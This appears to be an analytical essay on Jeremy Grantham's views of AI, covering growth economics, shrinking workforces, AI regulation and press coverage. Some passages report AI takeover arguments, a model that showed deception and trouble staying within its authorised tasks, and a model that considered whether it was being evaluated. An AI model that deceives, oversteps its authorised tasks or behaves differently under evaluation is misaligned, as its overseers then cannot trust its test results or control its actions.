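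The other side's best argument is that growth could speed up if AI did the work people do now. In *Valuing AI*, Chancellor cites a report from the foundation Coefficient Giving on how advanced AI could have the economy "doubling every 2-3 years", or growing 26% to 41% a year. Tom Davidson explained the reasoning in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), written for the same foundation, then called Open Philanthropy. For most of history, more food supported more people, who had more ideas, including ideas about how to grow food, so growth sped up over the centuries. This loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when richer families began to have fewer children. AI and robots that could do all human work would restore it, because a richer economy could build more of them.

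If a machine that does a worker's job costs $100,000 and earns $30,000 a year after upkeep, an owner who spends all the earnings on more machines increases their number by 30% a year. No human workforce has ever grown that fast. Growth speeds up if some of the machines work on making the next ones cheaper.

Grantham's objection doesn't fully answer this argument, because a limit on the economy's size doesn't restrict how fast it can grow before reaching that limit. The world uses about 19 terawatts of energy, and the sun delivers thousands of times as much to the earth's surface. If energy use grew in step with the economy, a thousandfold increase would take about 350 years at 2% growth and 26 years at 30%. Very fast growth would have to end within a few decades, but it would still matter enormously. Grantham also contradicts himself on energy, because he told Morningstar that people are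 almost certainly capable of producing an endless supply of cheap green energy.

A better version of his objection is that slow physical work limits growth. If AI designs houses for free but roofs take as long as ever to build, houses go up no faster. Mines, power stations and farms take years to build or expand, and an economy that needs all of them can't grow much faster than the slowest. Davidson's argument only works if machines can do that physical work too, and cheaply. Today's AI is far better at writing software than at digging copper, so Grantham is probably right to doubt growth of 10% or 20% in the next few years. Whether he is right about the next few decades depends mostly on whether robots learn to do the physical work.

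### Fewer workers

Grantham would like AI to succeed in at least one respect. Births are falling almost everywhere, and he expects the number of workers in rich countries and China to drop quickly. If AI is "half as good as some people believe", he told The Great Simplification, it will fit well with that decline. He hopes it can look after the old and keep society going until the world's population settles at around two billion, some time near 2200. (Who would own the gains if machines did all the work is another matter, and he worries about it.)

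At South Korea's recent birth rate of about 0.7 children per woman, each generation is a third the size of the one before. If a country's workforce shrank by two-thirds over 30 years, each remaining worker's output would have to grow by 3.7% a year to keep total output from falling. That is slightly faster than American productivity grew in its best forty years. AI could therefore be very valuable to an ageing country even if it produced growth far below the rates Grantham ridicules.

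He also wrote in *Valuing AI* that the future could be "very interesting indeed" if AI starts to make advances in biotechnology, materials and energy. It had already done so in biotechnology, where two Google DeepMind researchers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Better materials and cheaper energy would loosen the limits he says AI's enthusiasts ignore. But he isn't sure he would welcome the result. He told Morningstar that with a large population, cheap clean energy would only "hurtle us off the cliff that much faster", because people would be richer, do more and pollute more.

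## What he says about AI's dangers, and what the press reported

Grantham doubts that AI will make investors rich, but he takes its dangers seriously. Since 2023 he has argued that machines will become far more capable than people and that governments should regulate AI. He says much less about these dangers than about share prices, and news reports have often left them out.

### A million machines

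Grantham gave an early warning on WealthTrack in June 2023, in a passage that Hopkins transcribed. He said he didn't specialize in AI but did specialize in looking further ahead than other people. He asked viewers to imagine a million machines linked so that whatever one learns, they all know at once. Computers have had this advantage over people for sixty years, he said, but it didn't matter while they were stupid. He predicted that once each machine has an IQ of 200, people will panic and want to limit or destroy them "before they get ideas above their station".

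Grantham was certain that AI would far surpass people over the coming decades, provided society holds together. He agreed with those who want regulation, though he thought humanity had a poor record at that sort of thing. He called AI's short-term effect on the stock market "utterly trivial" by comparison.

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, had made nearly the same point about shared learning that May, when he left Google. That point is about half true of today's AI. A language model is a huge set of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. Every copy has the same numbers, so all copies share what the model learned in training. But the numbers normally stay fixed once people start using the model. If one copy works out how to fix a pump while talking to an engineer in Leeds, a copy talking to someone in Boston doesn't gain that knowledge.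 The lesson spreads only if it is saved where other copies can read it, such as in a shared file of notes, or if the developer uses the conversation to train a later model.

Shared learning is therefore slower than Grantham imagined, but it could still be very powerful. A million copies working for one hour each do 114 years of work in total. If the developer trained its next model on the useful parts, every copy of that model would start with the lessons of more than a lifetime of work, and no human profession can pass on experience that way.

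Shared learning explains how the machines might become more capable than people, but not why they would turn against them. Grantham didn't address this harder question until 2026.

### Robots at the country club

His other early worry was who would own the machines. He said on The Great Simplification that about 15 years earlier he had written a short piece about a beach country club where androids serve the members. One android messages the others that Fred, the last human helper, is a nice guy but starting to get in the way. After Fred goes, output per worker means nothing, and only the return on capital matters. The robots' owners sit in the club, perhaps behind barbed wire, while crowds of unemployed people wait outside for handouts.

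In that world, Grantham said, government's real job is to spread income around. Otherwise the people outside might starve, or revolt and be put down by the robots. He thinks America already fails to share income acceptably and has treated ordinary workers badly since about 1975.

This future is compatible with his view that competition will pass AI's gains on to customers. If the owners of robots competed as hard as he expects, they would earn only ordinary returns and their goods would be cheap, but people with no income still couldn't buy them.

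The arithmetic of sharing the income is also easier than his remark about barbed wire suggests. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers earn 60 and owners 40. Robots then double output to 200 and take every job, so all the income goes to the owners. A 30% tax would raise 60, enough to pay the former workers what they used to earn, and leave the owners with 140. The difficulty is political. People whose labour nobody needs can't go on strike, so they would depend on their votes, which might not always count.

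Grantham set this scene 300 years from now, assuming humanity has survived its other problems. That is hard to reconcile with his prediction on WealthTrack. If machines far surpass people within decades, they should be able to run a country club well before 2300.

### The book he found chilling

Grantham gave his most serious warning in writing, in *Valuing AI* (January 2026). There he called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, "a chilling and very persuasive read". Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow AI through training and can't reliably choose the goals it develops. They expect that an AI far more intelligent than people, if built with today's methods, would pursue its own goals, take the resources humans need to live, and kill everyone.

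Grantham supported this with two comparisons. The first was that "no invasive species has yet made friendly allowances for other species". This is true almost by definition, since biologists usually use "invasive" only for newcomers that spread and do harm. Many species that people have carried to new places have settled there without doing much damage. Natural selection also favored leaving more offspring in every species, whereas developers train AI to be useful to people. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that an AI can learn to act usefully in training without wanting what its developers want.

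His second comparison was better because it was closer to the book's argument. He wrote that technologically advanced civilisations have crushed less advanced ones, often casually. In the book's argument, AI doesn't have to hate people to harm them, just as a builder can pour concrete over an anthill without having anything against ants.

Grantham then gave a reason for hope. Over the last century or so, as people advanced scientifically and culturally, they came to value other groups and even other species more, and a still more intelligent mind might do the same. But he immediately added that AIs might decide humans are the biggest danger to life on earth, and would be "quite justified" in thinking so. An AI that cared about every species might therefore still be bad for humans. The human example isn't very reassuring either, since Grantham told The Great Simplification that the total weight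 of the world's insects has fallen by at least half, mostly over a period when people were supposedly learning to care about nature.

He has also run into a much smaller danger himself. When he and his colleagues searched for research on toxic chemicals and fertility with language models, the models made up plausible studies with convenient results and mixed them in with real ones. He wrote that these were errors "you would prefer not to catch". Such errors could easily mislead someone who, like him, already has strong opinions on the subject.

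Grantham says markets ignore the larger risks because investors assume that present conditions will continue. Chancellor's half of the paper quotes Hinton's fear of mass unemployment and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's fear of extinction, but gives a different reason for the market's behavior. He repeats an old market joke that you should always sell insurance against asteroids, because nobody would be left to collect. Similarly, an investor who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone gains nothing by selling shares, since cash would be worthless too. Share prices could therefore stay high even if every investor agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares. Grantham's explanation works better for lesser disasters, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack that shut down the banks, because most investors would survive them.

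### SpaceX and the hope that AI is hype

By mid-2026 Grantham had combined his warnings about an AI bubble and AI's dangers in one argument. SpaceX had gone public at a value of $1.7 trillion, and he told Morningstar that about 90% of its projections depended on AI. He argued that either the price was hype and would collapse, on which he would bet at least 90%, or AI would become so powerful that "our lives will be clearly at very severe risk". He concluded that we should hope it is hype, because the alternative is much worse.

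At least two other outcomes are possible. One is that SpaceX makes enough profit to justify its price without endangering anyone. At 20 times earnings, a company worth $1.7 trillion needs a profit of $85 billion a year. Nvidia recently made most of that in three months by selling chips, and nobody is yet being "bossed around by our automaton friends". Grantham could fairly answer that Nvidia leads its market, while SpaceX loses money and its AI trails that of Anthropic and OpenAI. Those are good reasons to doubt SpaceX's price, but they don't show that only dangerous AI could justify it.

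The other, worse possibility is that the shares crash and AI becomes dangerous anyway. Another company might build it, or several might build it and compete away the profits. Grantham should find this quite likely, since he expects AI to follow the railways and the internet, whose shares crashed before they changed the world. He told MoneyWeek that AI too "will rise from the ashes".

His 90% therefore doesn't measure how safe we are from AI. Suppose there is a 90% chance that SpaceX's shares collapse, and a 20% chance that someone builds dangerous AI in the decades after a collapse. The chance of a crash followed by dangerous AI is then 18%, which is more than the 10% he leaves for the price being justified. The 20% is only an illustration, but in 2023 Grantham saw no chance that AI would stay below human level for decades. A crash might delay dangerous AI by making money for data centres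 scarce, but it wouldn't remove the danger.

### Is AI like an untested drug?

Grantham also told Morningstar that releasing AI is like selling drugs without testing them first, and that AI could be much more dangerous than any drug. "There are no equivalent restrictions on AI," he said. He is right about America if "equivalent" means a regulator that must approve each product before sale. Drug companies there have to show in trials that a new medicine is safe and effective, while AI companies can release a new model when they choose.

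But some laws already regulate AI. California's law on the most advanced AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers, according to The Paypers (November 2026) in *New York RAISE Act*. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Its fines for a first violation run up to $1 million, which OpenAI takes in about every 13 minutes. Illinois will go further by requiring yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster (July 2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The European Union also requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. These laws are more like the rules for a factory, which must have a safety plan and report its accidents, than the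 rules for a new drug, which must be approved before it is sold.

Developers also test their models before release, so Grantham exaggerated when he said they just get them out as fast as they can. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) describes how OpenAI held back a model that fell short of its standards. The model had reportedly shown more deception and more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. Still, OpenAI set the standards, ran the tests and made the decision itself, whereas a drug company cannot approve its own medicine.

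The comparison with drugs also makes testing AI sound easier than it is. An AI might behave better because it is being tested, which a pill can't do. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases, an Anthropic model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation. So even if governments adopted the system Grantham seems to want, passing the tests would mean less for an AI than it does for a drug.

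Grantham hasn't said much about what that system should be. He has backed AI regulation in general and complained that there isn't enough of it, but he doesn't appear to have endorsed a particular law or signed any of the well-known public statements on AI risk. He is very specific on other subjects. He told The Great Simplification that he wants a carbon tax, a ban on share buybacks and workers on the boards of large companies, and he told Morningstar that the European Union has banned 1,500 chemicals in cosmetics while America has banned 12.

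He does not appear to fund work on AI safety either. His foundation puts most of its money into green technology, and he told The Great Simplification that it has also paid for research on falling sperm counts. This suggests that he still ranks AI well below other threats.

### How his emphasis moved

After the 2023 warning, the danger of AI got little attention. On The Great Simplification, he talked about AI for about six minutes of more than two hours, after the host, Nate Hagens, brought it up. AI was one of seven topics GMO listed for his March 2024 podcast. That August, The Investor's Podcast's *STOCK MARKET BUBBLES, AI, & CLIMATE CHANGE* (2024) had AI in its title but not in its list of what listeners would learn.

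The clearest sign that Grantham ranks other dangers above AI comes from July 2025, when Wilfred Frost gave him a bonus episode on long-term risks to the market and humanity. The description of The Master Investor Podcast's *Jeremy Grantham Part II* (2025) names toxicity, declining fertility and climate change as the biggest risks, but not AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares published their book two months later, and by January Grantham was recommending it. The book may well have changed his emphasis, though AI had also improved a great deal since 2023. He told Morningstar in mid-2026 that people neglect the long-term factors that affect their survival, "including, as it turns out, AI". The phrase "as it turns out" suggests he had recently added AI to the list.

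Even then he kept AI apart from his main concerns. In the same interview he said he was "pretty well convinced that the doomers are right". He meant people who worry about climate change, scarce resources and toxic chemicals, all of which he named, though people who follow AI would take "doomers" to mean those who expect it to destroy humanity.

His most popular interview of 2026, The Diary Of CEO's *Stock Market EMERGENCY* (2026), had a similar balance. Of its 106 minutes, the chapters on AI's risks take up about seven, and those on fertility and toxic chemicals about 26. One chapter covers whether AI should have a maternal instinct, an idea from Hinton that Rogelberg (2025) had reported the previous summer in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*. Hinton reasons that a mother is a rare example of a more capable being that lets a less capable one control it. He wants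 developers to build a mother's care into AI, whereas Grantham had written in January only that an advanced mind might come to value others by itself.

Other interviews that summer, including Odd Lots and the excerpt MoneyWeek printed in July, kept to business. Interviewers choose most of the questions, and most of his interviewers cover investing, so what he talks about most in public is an imperfect guide to what worries him.

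### What the press passed on

The press barely covered Grantham's 2023 warning. Pringle wrote up the WealthTrack interview for Fortune five days after it aired, leading with his 70% chance of a crash. She quoted his remark that some brilliant people think AI is just a parrot while others think it will change everything. She also reported his guess that AI wouldn't affect the market in time to matter for the current bubble. She left out everything he said between those two remarks about the million machines, the IQ of 200 and the need for regulation. In Hopkins's transcript, the enthusiasts think AI will double productivity "for decades", but Fortune's version of the quotation omits those two words.

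WealthTrack itself did little better, leaving superhuman machines out of its summary. It wrote that AI could have a major impact on the economy and that Grantham considers climate change the world's most important issue. The one headline that mentioned the million machines came from Hopkins, who writes for a website about cheap shares.

The Diary of a CEO made Grantham sound more certain about the timing of a crash than he was. He had allowed for anything from days to a few years, but the episode's first title told listeners to sell because "The Collapse Is Weeks Away!", and Black Country Radio later listed it under a title that said the crash was already here. A short video from the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, *大空头“火力全开”2.0*, got this right, telling viewers that the bubble would probably burst in the next few years. The Diary of a CEO's list of what Grantham explains covers portfolios, house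 prices, chemicals and profits, but not the dangers of AI.

People who wrote about the episode focused mostly on his investment advice. *Sell It All*, by davemadvisors, set out the portfolio Grantham recommended: no American shares, 60% in foreign share indexes, up to 10% in precious metals and the rest in bonds. Podcast Insider's *Stock Market EMERGENCY* mentioned the potential risks of AI, but the three quotations it highlighted were about bubbles, foreign shares and fertility. This focus is understandable, since Grantham is famous for warning about bubbles and had told everyone to sell.

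Some headlines could give the wrong idea about what worries Grantham. When Lichtenberg wrote in May 2026 about the "AI wars" and blood in the streets, he meant competition between companies. His April headline described the AI boom as hiding a deeper crisis of "falling sperm counts, shrinking populations, and vanishing resources", which is roughly how Grantham ranks these problems.

Morningstar did the most to pass on his warning about AI. *Jeremy Grantham on SpaceX*, Arnott's short version of the mid-2026 interview, has a headline about the share sale but keeps his comparison of AI with untested drugs and his hope that AI is hype. Two of its subheadings are about the danger. One quotes him as complaining of "a chronic lack of controls", though he had said "almost chronic". The excerpt leaves out his remark about the doomers, which readers could have mistaken for a remark about AI.
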